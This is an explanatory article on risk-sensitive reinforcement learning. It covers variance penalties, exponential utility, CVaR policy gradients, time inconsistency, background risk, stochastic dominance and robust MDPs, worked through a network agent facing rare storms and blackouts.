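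The method was tested on a 12-by-12 grid with a frozen area in the middle. Rewards in the frozen area are random but have the same average as elsewhere, so only an agent that penalises variance has a reason to go around it. With the penalty, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed about the same.

Panda and colleagues also simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 sensor measurements. The agent adjusted the current and voltage of a heater. The simulator added more noise near the limits of the operating range and after abrupt adjustments, so the agent's own choices determined much of the risk. The penalty cut the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52 and raised the average of the worst 10% of returns from 50.77 to 52.55, but the average current that the wire could carry without resistance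 fell from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes. A penalty 100 times larger reduced the standard deviation only to 4.16.

### Exponential utility and numerical overflow

Exponential utility turns a sum of rewards into a product, because $e^{\beta(r_1 + r_2)} = e^{\beta r_1}e^{\beta r_2}$. The result is a Bellman equation that multiplies where the ordinary one adds:

$$Z(s,a) = e^{\beta r(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}[Z(s')]$$

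Here $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta G}$ from that point on. An agent can estimate $Z$ without bias from sampled transitions, but $e^{\beta G}$ grows or shrinks exponentially with the return. With $\beta = -1$, a loss of 1,000 gives $e^{1000}$, which is too large for a standard floating-point number, and a gain of 1,000 gives $e^{-1000}$, which rounds to zero.

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, avoid this by working with logarithms. Their network outputs $x$, an estimate of $\log Z$, and training moves it towards a target $y$. The gradient contains the factor $e^x(e^x - e^y)$, which they rewrite as

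$$e^{x}(e^{x}-e^{y}) = e^{x+\max(x,y)}\, f(x,y), \qquad |f(x,y)| \le 1.$$

Only the first factor can now become extreme. Subtracting a constant from its exponent and clipping the result keeps the updates manageable. In a pole-balancing task, this version learned the best policy for all four values of $\beta$ tested, while learning $Z$ directly did so for only one.

The main tests used three simulated robots: a swimmer, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The robots earned reward for moving fast in either direction, but the simulator added noise to the reward on one side of the track. The noise averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 10 for the swimmer and the cheetah and 7 for the ant. Over ten training runs per task, the new agent learned to spend little time in the noisy region and outperformed an earlier exponential method in all three tasks. It performed about as well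 overall as a leading variance-based method, and better with the ant. In a separate balancing task, changing $\beta$ from −1 to 1 made the agent seek out the noisy region instead of avoiding it.

The noise in these tests comes from the environment, but the agent decides whether to risk exposure, as with storm damage. The tests don't cover losses the agent can't avoid, like the blackout.

For an agent that runs indefinitely, the multiplicative equation becomes an eigenvalue problem. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, solve it by applying the equation repeatedly and rescaling the result each time so that the numbers don't grow without limit. They prove the first bounds on how much data such an agent needs when it has no model of the environment. The number of samples needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly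 as $1/\epsilon^2$. The constants depend on the problem and may be very large when losses are rare and severe.

Choosing $\beta$ still takes trial and error. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) calculated the minimum performance that trained agents are guaranteed to reach when an adversary distorts their observations (*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*). Training with more risk aversion raised this guaranteed minimum up to a point, beyond which the policies became too cautious and the minimum fell.

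### CVaR gradients discard most runs

CVaR methods often use a policy gradient. The agent collects $N$ runs with returns $R_i$, finds their $\alpha$-quantile $\hat q$, and uses only the runs at or below it:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

With 400 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the agent learns from only about 20 of them. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size.

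Rare losses make this worse. Suppose the network agent rents the link on a random half of all days, treats each day as a run, and tries to improve its worst 1% of runs. About 67% of 400-day batches contain no storm. In those batches, the lowest return is −2, the cost of the rent. The quantile is also −2, so $R_i - \hat q$ is zero for every run in the sum and the policy doesn't change.

The worst runs can also be misleading. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that a run may be among the worst because conditions were harsh, even if the agent chose well. Blackouts would therefore distort this gradient as they do the ordinary one.

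CVaR training can also fail to learn from good choices, because it uses only the worst runs. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 more points. This path has the better average return, but a longer path around the zone is best for the worst 5% of runs. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half its runs, but these runs went well and so were never among the worst 5%. In most batches, none of the worst runs met the guard or reached the target, so they all returned exactly −32 and the gradient was zero.

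### Sampling harsh conditions on purpose

Greenberg and colleagues propose a remedy called CeSoR, which treats the conditions and the agent's choices separately. It requires some control over the conditions during training, such as the probability of a guard. It makes two changes:

1. A sampler learns which conditions lead to the worst returns and produces them more often, using importance weights to correct for the change. A fifth of the runs keep the original conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent learns.
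2. The policy update starts by using all runs, as if $\alpha$ were 1, and lowers $\alpha$ to its target over the first 80% of training.

The agent can therefore learn from successful strategies while facing harsh conditions. In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path. The agent still failed to learn from successful strategies with only the first change, and it learned the short path with only the second.

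In a driving task, the agent followed an erratic driver who braked hard in 0.2% of decisions, whatever the agent did. CeSoR learned to keep a greater distance and reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of runs by 28%. The standard CVaR method did worse on those runs than an agent trained only on average return. In a third task, the agent allocated servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. CeSoR kept five servers running and added more during surges, while the standard CVaR agent kept eight running all the time.

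Practice under harsh conditions helps in these tasks because the agent can reduce its exposure. But CeSoR's sampler favours conditions that produce low returns, whether or not the agent's choices matter there. In the maze, the sampler gradually returned to the original guard settings once the agent avoided the zone. In the network, it would keep producing blackouts, a problem similar to OFFER's.

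Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a quantile gradient to the usual CVaR gradient. This alternative doesn't require control over the conditions. They use quantiles because CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to $\alpha$, and a quantile, unlike CVaR, has a form of Bellman equation that lets every run contribute.

In a similar maze, with only 20 runs per update, their agent quickly settled on the safe path, while the standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy. In a moon-landing task, landing on the right half of the ground added a random reward that averaged zero. Of the agents tested, only theirs learned to land on the left almost every time. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

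### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is, instead of only the average. Its Bellman equation relates whole distributions:

$$G(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\, G(s',a')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a network to output any quantile of the return. To act on the CVaR at 10%, for example, an agent can average the quantiles below 10% for each action and pick the action with the highest average.

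The learned distribution describes aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, so it can't account for storms missing from the records. It also doesn't separate losses of the same size by cause.

### When past losses change the next choice

CVaR of the total return has another odd consequence, which is that the best action can depend on losses the agent has already suffered. Suppose a network operates for two days. On the first day, there is a 10% chance of a blackout that costs 1,000, whatever the agent does. On the second day, ordinary repair costs 20, while fast repair costs 100 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The agent wants to minimize its average total cost in the worst 20% of cases:

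| Repair after a blackout | Repair after a quiet day | Average cost in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Ordinary | 515 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 520 |
| Fast | Fast | 550 |
| Ordinary | Fast | 555 |

The best policy uses fast repair only after a blackout. Every run with a blackout is already among the worst 20%, so the agent can only lower the average cost of those runs, and fast repair costs only 10 on average. After a quiet day, only the worst ninth of outcomes count towards the worst 20% overall. Fast repair costs 90 on average in that ninth, so ordinary repair is better.

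The blackout does not affect repair costs, but it changes which repair the agent should choose. An outage of the same size caused by the agent would change the choice in the same way.

If the agent reconsidered on the second day and looked only at future costs, it would abandon this plan. The worst 20% of outcomes from fast repair cost 50 on average, so the agent would choose ordinary repair even after a blackout. This conflict between earlier and later judgments is called time inconsistency. Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* that it affects distributional agents that apply the same CVaR level to future rewards at every step.

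Limits on variance can produce even stranger plans. In an example from *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), an agent that happens to avoid a cost in the first stage deliberately seeks losses later, because an unusually good total would increase the variance.

To follow its original CVaR plan, the agent must track its past rewards, so Bäuerle and Ott (2011) add the running total of rewards to the state. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) explains that this splits the problem into two levels. For any fixed $y$ in the CVaR formula, the agent solves an ordinary MDP in which the only reward is $-(y-G)^+$ at the end, and an outer search finds the best $y$.

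In the two-day example, the best $y$ is −20. After a blackout, the expected shortfall below −20 is 990 with fast repair and 1,000 with ordinary repair. After a quiet day, it is 8 with fast repair and 0 with ordinary repair. An agent that knows the running total can therefore choose correctly in both cases.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine this idea with distributional learning. They call the running total the "stock" and update it as

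$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma},$$

where dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. The designer can also change the agent's goal by changing the initial stock. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could achieve various scores on request.

The enlarged state makes the agent's choices consistent with its plan, but it doesn't remove the influence of exogenous losses, because the running total doesn't record what caused each loss. In the two-day example, the blackout runs would make up the entire worst 10%, so CVaR at that level would give the agent no reason to prefer either repair method after a quiet day. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) breaks such ties by choosing the policy with the best average among those with the best CVaR.

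Nested CVaR also avoids time inconsistency, by applying the risk measure separately at every step, working backwards from the end. Past losses then do not affect the choice, but the caution compounds from step to step. Gagne and Dayan give an example in which each step has a 5% chance of ending the run before the agent earns its reward. Nested CVaR at the 10% level treats this chance as 50% at every step. At the 1% level, it would treat a storm with a daily probability of 1 in 1,000 as if that probability were 10%.

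With exponential utility and no discounting, the agent's choices also don't depend on past losses. Because $e^{\beta(\text{past} + \text{future})} = e^{\beta \cdot \text{past}} \, e^{\beta \cdot \text{future}}$, past losses multiply every option's score by the same factor without changing their ranking. In the two-day example, the agent would choose the same repair method after a blackout as after a quiet day.

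## How an unavoidable risk changes choices among avoidable ones

In the two-day example, a blackout that had already happened changed which repair method was best. The possibility of a blackout can also change a choice, even when the agent decides only once and cannot influence the blackout. Economists call such a risk a background risk, meaning an independent risk that the agent must bear whichever option it chooses.

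Let $X$ be the return from the agent's chosen option and $W$ the return from the background risk. Independence determines how most of the objectives score the total:

| Objective | Score of $X + W$ |
|---|---|
| Average return | $\mathbb{E}[X] + \mathbb{E}[W]$ |
| Mean minus variance | $(\mathbb{E}[X] - \lambda\mathrm{Var}(X)) + (\mathbb{E}[W] - \lambda\mathrm{Var}(W))$ |
| Exponential utility | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta W}]$ |
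| Worst case | $\min X + \min W$ |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\mathbb{E}[X] + \mathbb{E}[W] - \lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(W)}$ |

In the first four rows, $W$ adds the same amount to every option's score, so it cannot change the ranking as long as all the scores are finite. In the last row, the square root makes the amount $W$ adds depend on the option's own risk.

Suppose the spare link rents for 2 a day and the penalty is 0.05 times the standard deviation. Without blackouts, the score is −2.3 with the link and −2.6 without it, so the agent rents it. With blackouts, the scores are −4.7 and −4.2, so the agent does not rent it. The link removes the same amount of variance in both cases, but with blackouts it lowers the standard deviation by only 12.9 instead of 28.4, which is too little to justify the extra cost.

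A limit on the probability of an error state can have the opposite effect. Suppose every loss of 1,000 counts as an error and the operator allows a probability of 0.15% a day. Without blackouts, the agent could choose not to rent the link, since storms alone have a probability of 0.1%. Blackouts raise the total to almost 0.2%, so the agent has to rent the link.

### The CVaR reversal

An agent that maximizes CVaR can make the opposite choice from one that maximizes expected return. Suppose an agent can either take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The gamble's expected return is 0.4, so an agent maximizing expected return accepts it. An agent maximizing CVaR at the 10% level, which is its average return in the worst 10% of cases, takes the 0 because the gamble pays −5 in all of those cases.

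Now add an independent loss of 100 with probability 0.1 to both options. The worst 10% of cases are now exactly the cases with the big loss. The certain option scores −100. With the gamble, nine-tenths of those cases end at −99 and one-tenth at −105, so the score is

$$0.9 \times (-99) + 0.1 \times (-105) = -99.6,$$

and the agent accepts the gamble. The gamble's own bad outcome usually happens on days without the big loss, when the total is only −5 and falls outside the worst 10%. Within the worst 10%, the agent sees the gamble's good and bad outcomes at their ordinary frequencies. It is therefore neutral about the one risk it controls, and the gamble's average of +0.4 decides the matter.

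The effect depends on how the probability of the background loss, $q$, compares with the CVaR level $\alpha$. If the loss $L$ is larger than the whole range of the agent's own outcomes, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X+W) = \begin{cases} \frac{q}{\alpha}\,(\mathbb{E}[X] - L) + \frac{\alpha - q}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\frac{\alpha-q}{1-q}}(X) & q < \alpha \\[4pt] \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/q}(X) - L & q \ge \alpha \end{cases}$$

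If the background loss is very rare, it makes up only a small part of the tail, so the agent stays cautious. The agent also stays cautious if the loss is very common, because it then considers only the worst of the cases in which the loss occurs. At the 10% level, the agent accepts this gamble only if the probability of the background loss is between about 9.3% and 16.7%. Making the loss larger has no further effect.

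The same effect appears in the network example. Without blackouts, the average return in the worst 0.1% of days is −102 with the link and −1,000 without it. With blackouts, the averages are −1,002.1 and −1,001, so an agent with this objective stops protecting the network from storms. Subtracting blackout losses from the reward before applying CVaR would restore the original choice, but it would also change the objective. Under expected return, as shown earlier, the same subtraction doesn't affect the agent's choice.

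The subtraction isn't always an improvement, because sometimes the total is what matters. An operator with reserves of 1,500 could survive either a storm or a blackout alone. Without the link, a storm would bankrupt it only if a blackout happened on the same day.

When the alternative is a certain return, a background risk can lead a CVaR agent to accept a gamble it would otherwise refuse, but never to refuse one it would otherwise accept. The CVaR of a sum of returns is at least the sum of their CVaRs, so a gamble with a higher CVaR than the certain return is still the better choice when the background risk is added to both. Quiggin (2003) shows in *Background risk in generalized expected utility theory* that, for a wide range of risk-averse preferences outside ordinary expected utility, bearing one risk makes another independent risk more attractive.

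### Why people may become more cautious

Much of the economic literature on background risk reaches the opposite conclusion. It starts from expected utility, in which a person values final wealth $w$ by a function $u(w)$ and maximizes the average of $u(w)$. A person with a wealth of 106 and logarithmic utility accepts the same gamble, because it raises expected utility by 0.0036.

Now add the independent loss of 100 with probability 0.1. If that loss occurs, the person has 6 left, and losing another 5 would be close to ruin. At that wealth, the gamble lowers expected utility by 0.0404. The overall change is

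$$0.9 \times 0.0036 - 0.1 \times 0.0404 \approx -0.0008,$$

and the person now declines. The same background loss makes the CVaR agent accept the gamble and the person with logarithmic utility refuse it.

Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, called this pattern risk vulnerability. A utility function is risk vulnerable if adding an unfair background risk (one with a zero or negative average) makes a risk-averse person more averse to every other independent risk. Equivalently, an unfair background risk can never make an undesirable risk desirable. Adding such a background risk also leads the person to put less money into risky assets. In the same year, Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger studied changes in a background risk that a person already bears.

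The usual measure of caution is absolute risk aversion, $r(w) = -u''(w)/u'(w)$. A small background risk with an average of zero and variance $s^2$ changes it by approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,\big(r'' - 2\,r\,r'\big).$$

For exponential utility, $r$ is constant and the change is zero, as in the table. For logarithmic utility, $r = 1/w$ and the change is $2s^2/w^3$, which is larger at lower wealth. Keenan and Snow (2003) study an index of this local effect in *Locally Greater Vulnerability to Background Risk*. For background risks of any size, Gollier and Pratt give a sufficient condition: $r$ decreases with wealth and $r'' \ge r'r$. Any $r$ that decreases with wealth at a slowing rate meets this condition.

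*Variance Vulnerability, Background Risks, and Mean-Variance Preferences* similarly gives conditions under which a background risk makes people who care only about the mean and standard deviation more cautious, assuming normally distributed risks. In the network example, which used a fixed penalty per unit of standard deviation, background risk reduced caution, so the effect depends on how a person trades mean against standard deviation.

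Laboratory experiments by Beaud and Willinger (2015) and survey data analyzed by Guiso and Paiella (2008) provide some evidence that people who already bear a risk are less willing to take another. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, by Bacon, Conte and Moffatt, examines the case where the gains and losses from the background risk average zero.

### When the higher average always wins

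In a third group of results, a suitable background risk makes nearly everyone choose the option with the higher average. These results use first-order stochastic dominance, in which option $A$ dominates option $B$ if, for every $x$, $A$ is at least as likely as $B$ to return $x$ or more, and for some $x$ it is more likely. For example, a ticket that pays \$2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays \$1 if it lands heads, although the second ticket pays more when the coin lands heads. Anyone who prefers more money to less and cares only about the probabilities of each amount should take the \$2 ticket.

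In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) prove that if $X$ and $Y$ have finite averages and $\mathbb{E}[X] > \mathbb{E}[Y]$, there is an independent risk $Z$ such that $X + Z$ dominates $Y + Z$. Adding more independent noise to $Z$ preserves the dominance. They also show that if the averages are equal and $X$ has the lower variance, there is a $Z$ for which every risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility prefers $X + Z$ to $Y + Z$, provided the expectations exist.

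The proof begins with the cumulative distribution functions $F_X$ and $F_Y$, which give the probability of a return at or below each value. The area between them equals the difference in averages:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F_Y(t) - F_X(t)\big)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y] > 0$$

The difference $F_Y - F_X$ may be negative in places, but its integral is positive. Adding $Z$ replaces the difference at each point with a weighted average over nearby points. If the weights are almost equal across the whole range where $X$ and $Y$ differ, this average is also positive. It is hard to keep the average positive at every point, including far out in the tails of $Z$.

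Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show how much background risk is enough when the alternative is to decline a gamble. They compare two numbers. The size of a background risk with density $g$ is

$$S(W) = \Big(\sup_a \frac{g'(a)}{g(a)}\Big)^{-1},$$

which is large when the probability of ever-greater losses falls off slowly. The riskiness of a bounded gamble, $R(X)$, is the positive number that solves $\mathbb{E}[e^{-X/R}] = 1$. If the gamble has a positive average and $R(X) \le S(W)$, accepting it is dominant.

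The proof is short. Write $s$ for $S(W)$ and $G$ for the cumulative distribution function of $W$. The definition of $s$ implies that $G(a) = \phi(e^{a/s})$ for some increasing concave function $\phi$. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average, so

$$P(W + X \le a) = \mathbb{E}[G(a - X)] \le \phi\big(e^{a/s}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-X/s}]\big) \le \phi(e^{a/s}) = P(W \le a).$$

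The last inequality holds because $R(X) \le s$ means $\mathbb{E}[e^{-X/s}] \le 1$. Accepting the gamble therefore does not make a result as low as $a$ more likely, for any level $a$.

The gamble of +1 or −5 has a riskiness of about 5.4. If the background risk has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides, a standard deviation of 7.7 is enough to make accepting the gamble dominant. For an even chance of winning \$11 or losing \$10, a standard deviation of \$156 is enough.

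Similarly, Mu and colleagues prove that, of two bounded gambles, the one with the higher average dominates under every background risk with heavy enough tails on both sides.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

The loss of 100 with probability 0.1 has a standard deviation of 30, much more than 7.7, yet it does not make the gamble dominant. The agent can lose at most 100 with the certain option, but it can lose 105 with the gamble. Since neither option dominates, the CVaR agent and the person with logarithmic utility can prefer different options. The same is true of blackouts and storms, because when a background risk has a largest possible loss, taking the gamble still increases the most the agent can lose in total.

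A background risk with thin tails, such as a normally distributed one, is not enough to make accepting a gamble dominant, even if the risk is unlimited. When $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta W}]$ is finite, an agent with exponential utility ranks its options the same way with or without the background risk $W$. If it rejects a gamble without the background risk, it also rejects it when the risk is present, which would be impossible if accepting were dominant.

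This argument fails when the unavoidable risk has heavy tails. An agent with $\beta = -0.2$ would reject the gamble of +1 or −5 if it faced no other risk. Under the Laplace risk just described, its expected utility is minus infinity whether it accepts or not, so the formula no longer ranks the two options, although dominance still ranks them.

Risk vulnerability still holds, for a similar reason. Logarithmic utility is undefined for wealth below zero, so it cannot evaluate a risk of unlimited losses. Other utility functions with decreasing risk aversion may be defined at every level of wealth, but they fall at least exponentially as losses grow. If such a function rejects a favorable gamble, a background risk heavy enough to make the gamble dominant also makes expected utility minus infinity.

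The tails of the background risk matter less when a floor, such as bankruptcy, limits how much a person can lose. Mu and colleagues find that even a normally distributed background risk can then be enough to justify accepting a gamble. A person with an average wealth of \$100,000 and a floor of zero should accept the gamble to win \$11 or lose \$10 if their wealth has a standard deviation of at least \$3,319.

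Pomatto and colleagues also prove that no objective can combine all the attractive properties. Suppose an objective gives a finite score to every risk whose moments (the averages of its powers) are all finite. If it never scores a dominated option higher, and the scores of independent risks add up, then it must be the average return, apart from a choice of units. Each of the other objectives gives something up:

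- Exponential utility and the worst case are infinite for some of these risks.
- CVaR respects dominance, but its scores don't add up.
- Mean minus variance adds up but can violate dominance. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a free ticket with a 50% chance of winning 1,000 scores 500 − 2,500 = −2,000, so the agent would refuse it.

People do not seem to choose as the dominance results imply they should. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of wealthy bank clients in which 71% rejected a hypothetical gamble with even chances of winning \$550 or losing \$500. For an investor with \$100,000 in a stock index fund, the standard deviation of annual returns is around \$15,000, far more than the \$7,785 that would make this gamble dominant under a Laplace distribution. Mu and colleagues conclude that theories of choice need to allow for narrow framing, or judging a gamble separately from one's other risks. An agent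 that applies CVaR after removing exogenous losses from its reward is designed to judge gambles this way.

### Dominance as a complete decision theory

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) uses background risk to answer the problem of fanaticism, philosophers' term for the willingness to give up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. Maximizing expected value can require such trades. If the future could contain $10^{52}$ lives, a project with a $10^{-30}$ chance of securing that future would count for more than saving billions of people today, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

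Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. On its own, this rule is so permissive that it doesn't require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. But anyone who cares about the total value in the world faces a huge background risk, because nobody knows how much value the world already contains. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty makes the rule nearly agree with expected value maximization in ordinary choices, while leaving people free to decline the most extreme gambles.

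Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays $a$ with probability $p$, and the background has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 141. At $p = 0.5$, the bet has a positive average if $a$ is above 2, and taking it is dominant if $a$ is above about 2.01. But if $p$ is below about 1%, taking the bet is not dominant no matter how large $a$ is, because losing the stake makes very bad totals about 1% more likely. Winning can at most eliminate those totals, which is not enough if it happens less than 1% of the time.

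That limit falls as the spread of the background risk grows. If the spread is ten million times larger, the limit is about one in a billion, and the rule again requires gambles that look fanatical. Kosonen makes the same criticism in *Tiny probabilities of great value*.

A deeper objection is that distant events should not matter if nobody can affect them. In Kosonen's example, uncertainty about life on a planet 500 light-years away would change what people ought to do on Earth. Philosophers call the principle that rules this out separability. But even if it covers only independent risks, separability together with stochastic dominance leads back to fanaticism. A version that covers every kind of risk contradicts stochastic dominance in some games with infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney's rule avoids these problems by letting background uncertainty affect what people ought to do.

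Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, but considers dominance a useful backup where expected values fail. Tarsney has since defended a related middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023). He argues that a general refusal of fanatical gambles conflicts with three very plausible principles, and that people who dislike fanaticism should instead accept incomplete preferences, which neither require nor forbid such gambles.

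The independence assumption may also not hold. Someone unsure which kinds of minds can suffer is unsure about both the value already in the world and the value of helping a particular animal. These two uncertainties are correlated, so the theorems above do not apply.

For a learning agent, the greatest obstacle is learning the shape of the background risk's tail. In one of Pomatto and colleagues' examples, the background risk is 99% normal noise with a standard deviation of \$3,500, and the other 1% has heavier tails. That mixture makes an even chance of winning \$12 or losing \$10 dominant, while normal noise alone never would. An agent that makes 100 independent observations has a 37% chance of never seeing the heavier-tailed part, so whether the gamble is dominant can depend on losses the agent has never observed.

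## Acting when the probability of the rare event is unknown

So far, the network agent could mostly rely on a storm probability of 1 in 1,000 a day. Suppose instead that its only evidence is 1,000 days of records without a storm. The best-fitting estimate is zero, but a daily probability of 3 in 1,000 would produce such a record about 5% of the time. Renting the spare link for 0.5 a day is worthwhile if storms come more often than once in 1,800 days. The plausible range, from zero to 3 in 1,000, therefore includes rates on both sides of that threshold.

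An agent can choose the action with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. At the highest plausible storm rate, the agent loses 3.0 a day without the link and 0.8 with it, so it rents the link.

### Planning against a set of models

A robust MDP applies maximin to a sequence of decisions. It replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case average:

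$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[G]$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. The standard method for solving such problems is a robust Bellman equation, which *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits to papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

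One can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

The equation treats nature as an opponent that picks the worst transition probabilities in each state. This works only if nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, a condition called s-rectangularity. Without it, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Grand-Clément proves this with a graph in which the agent earns a reward at only one node. Nature can keep the agent away from that node longest by sending it through every other node first, if the graph allows such a tour. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether the tour exists, a problem known to be NP-hard.

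Exogenous events often break this condition, because the same weather affects every state. Suppose a reservoir alternates daily between full and nearly empty. Rain on a full day causes a flood loss of 10, and a dry day when the reservoir is nearly empty causes a shortage loss of 10. The probability of rain $p$ is the same every day, but the agent knows only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected loss over two days is $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$, whatever the value of $p$. A rectangular model allows the probability to be 0.8 on full days and 0.2 on nearly empty ones, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 16. An agent using that model would accept a certain loss of up to 16 to avoid the risk, which is 6 too much.

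Some robust MDPs go further and let nature choose the transition probabilities separately for each action. The agent then plans as if the weather could respond to its actions, although an exogenous process by definition does not. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) partly fixes this by having a few shared factors determine the transition probabilities in all states. Nature chooses each factor independently, and the problem remains solvable. In tests, the resulting policies performed better than those from an s-rectangular model.

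The set of models usually comes from data. If it has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the robust policy's expected return has at least a 95% chance of being no lower than the calculated worst case. After 1,000 days of fast repair without an outage, the highest plausible outage rate is again 3 in 1,000. At that rate, fast repair gains 0.5 a day and loses 3.0 on average, so a maximin agent stops using it. The agent would need about 6,000 outage-free days of fast repair, more than 16 years, to start using it again. It collects no more of that data once it stops, so it may never go back. It collects data about storms whatever it does, and after about 5,400 days without one, it would give up the link.

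Learning during a run can improve the worst case. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first transition reveals which of two possible models is true. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that uses this information has a worst-case return of about 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the best policy that ignores the past. With rare events, a single observation is much less informative.

### Risk aversion as limited pessimism

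An agent that maximizes CVaR also protects itself against some errors in its model. CVaR has a second formula, known as its dual form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi G] \quad \text{with } 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ and } \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$$

Here $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. At the 1% level, nature can make any outcome up to 100 times as likely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example where the link rents for 2 a day, nature would raise the storm probability from 0.1% to 10%. The average loss would then be 100 without the link and 12 with it, the same as the CVaR figures calculated earlier from the worst 1% of days.

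*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to sequences. Nature can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any run must not exceed $1/\alpha$. The worst-case average under this limit equals the CVaR of the total. For example, suppose the probability of storms on both of two particular days is 1 in a million. CVaR at the 1% level lets nature raise this to at most 1 in 10,000. Nested CVaR lets nature multiply the storm probability by 100 on each day, so the probability of storms on both days can rise to 1 in 100. Nested risk measures correspond to robust MDPs with rectangular sets, and both are very cautious because they allow the worst case at every step.

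The limit on the multipliers also explains why an unavoidable loss could make a CVaR agent accept a gamble. The background loss in that example had a probability of 10%, and CVaR at the 10% level allows a multiplier of 10. The worst case uses the whole multiplier to make the background loss certain, which leaves the odds of the gamble unchanged. A robust agent with a separate range of probabilities for each event doesn't have this problem. If the total loss is the sum of the losses from each event, a wider range for blackouts lowers the worst case of every option equally, and the agent remains just as cautious about storms.

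However, CVaR's reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it affects only events with a nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. An agent that estimates the storm rate as zero after 1,000 quiet days will therefore ignore storms at every CVaR level.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car. A short route through three hazardous squares has a better average reward than a detour, but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The agents plan from recorded data that may contain few observations of the hazardous squares. An agent that maximizes average reward always takes the short route. A CVaR agent that relies on the observed crash frequency also takes it when the data contain no crash. A third agent, which applies CVaR to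 a set of plausible probability distributions called a credal set, never crashed, regardless of the amount of data. A distribution belongs to the set if it makes the data at least a chosen fraction as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. If that fraction is 5%, 1,000 quiet days give the same range as before, from zero to about 0.3%.

Löhr and colleagues use one parameter for the CVaR level and another for the size of the credal set, so a designer can set how cautious the agent is about known odds separately from how much evidence it needs before trusting an estimate. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) combines the two kinds of caution by applying CVaR to an agent with a probability distribution over possible models. An adversary can distort both the agent's beliefs about the models and the transitions within each model, within a single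 overall limit.

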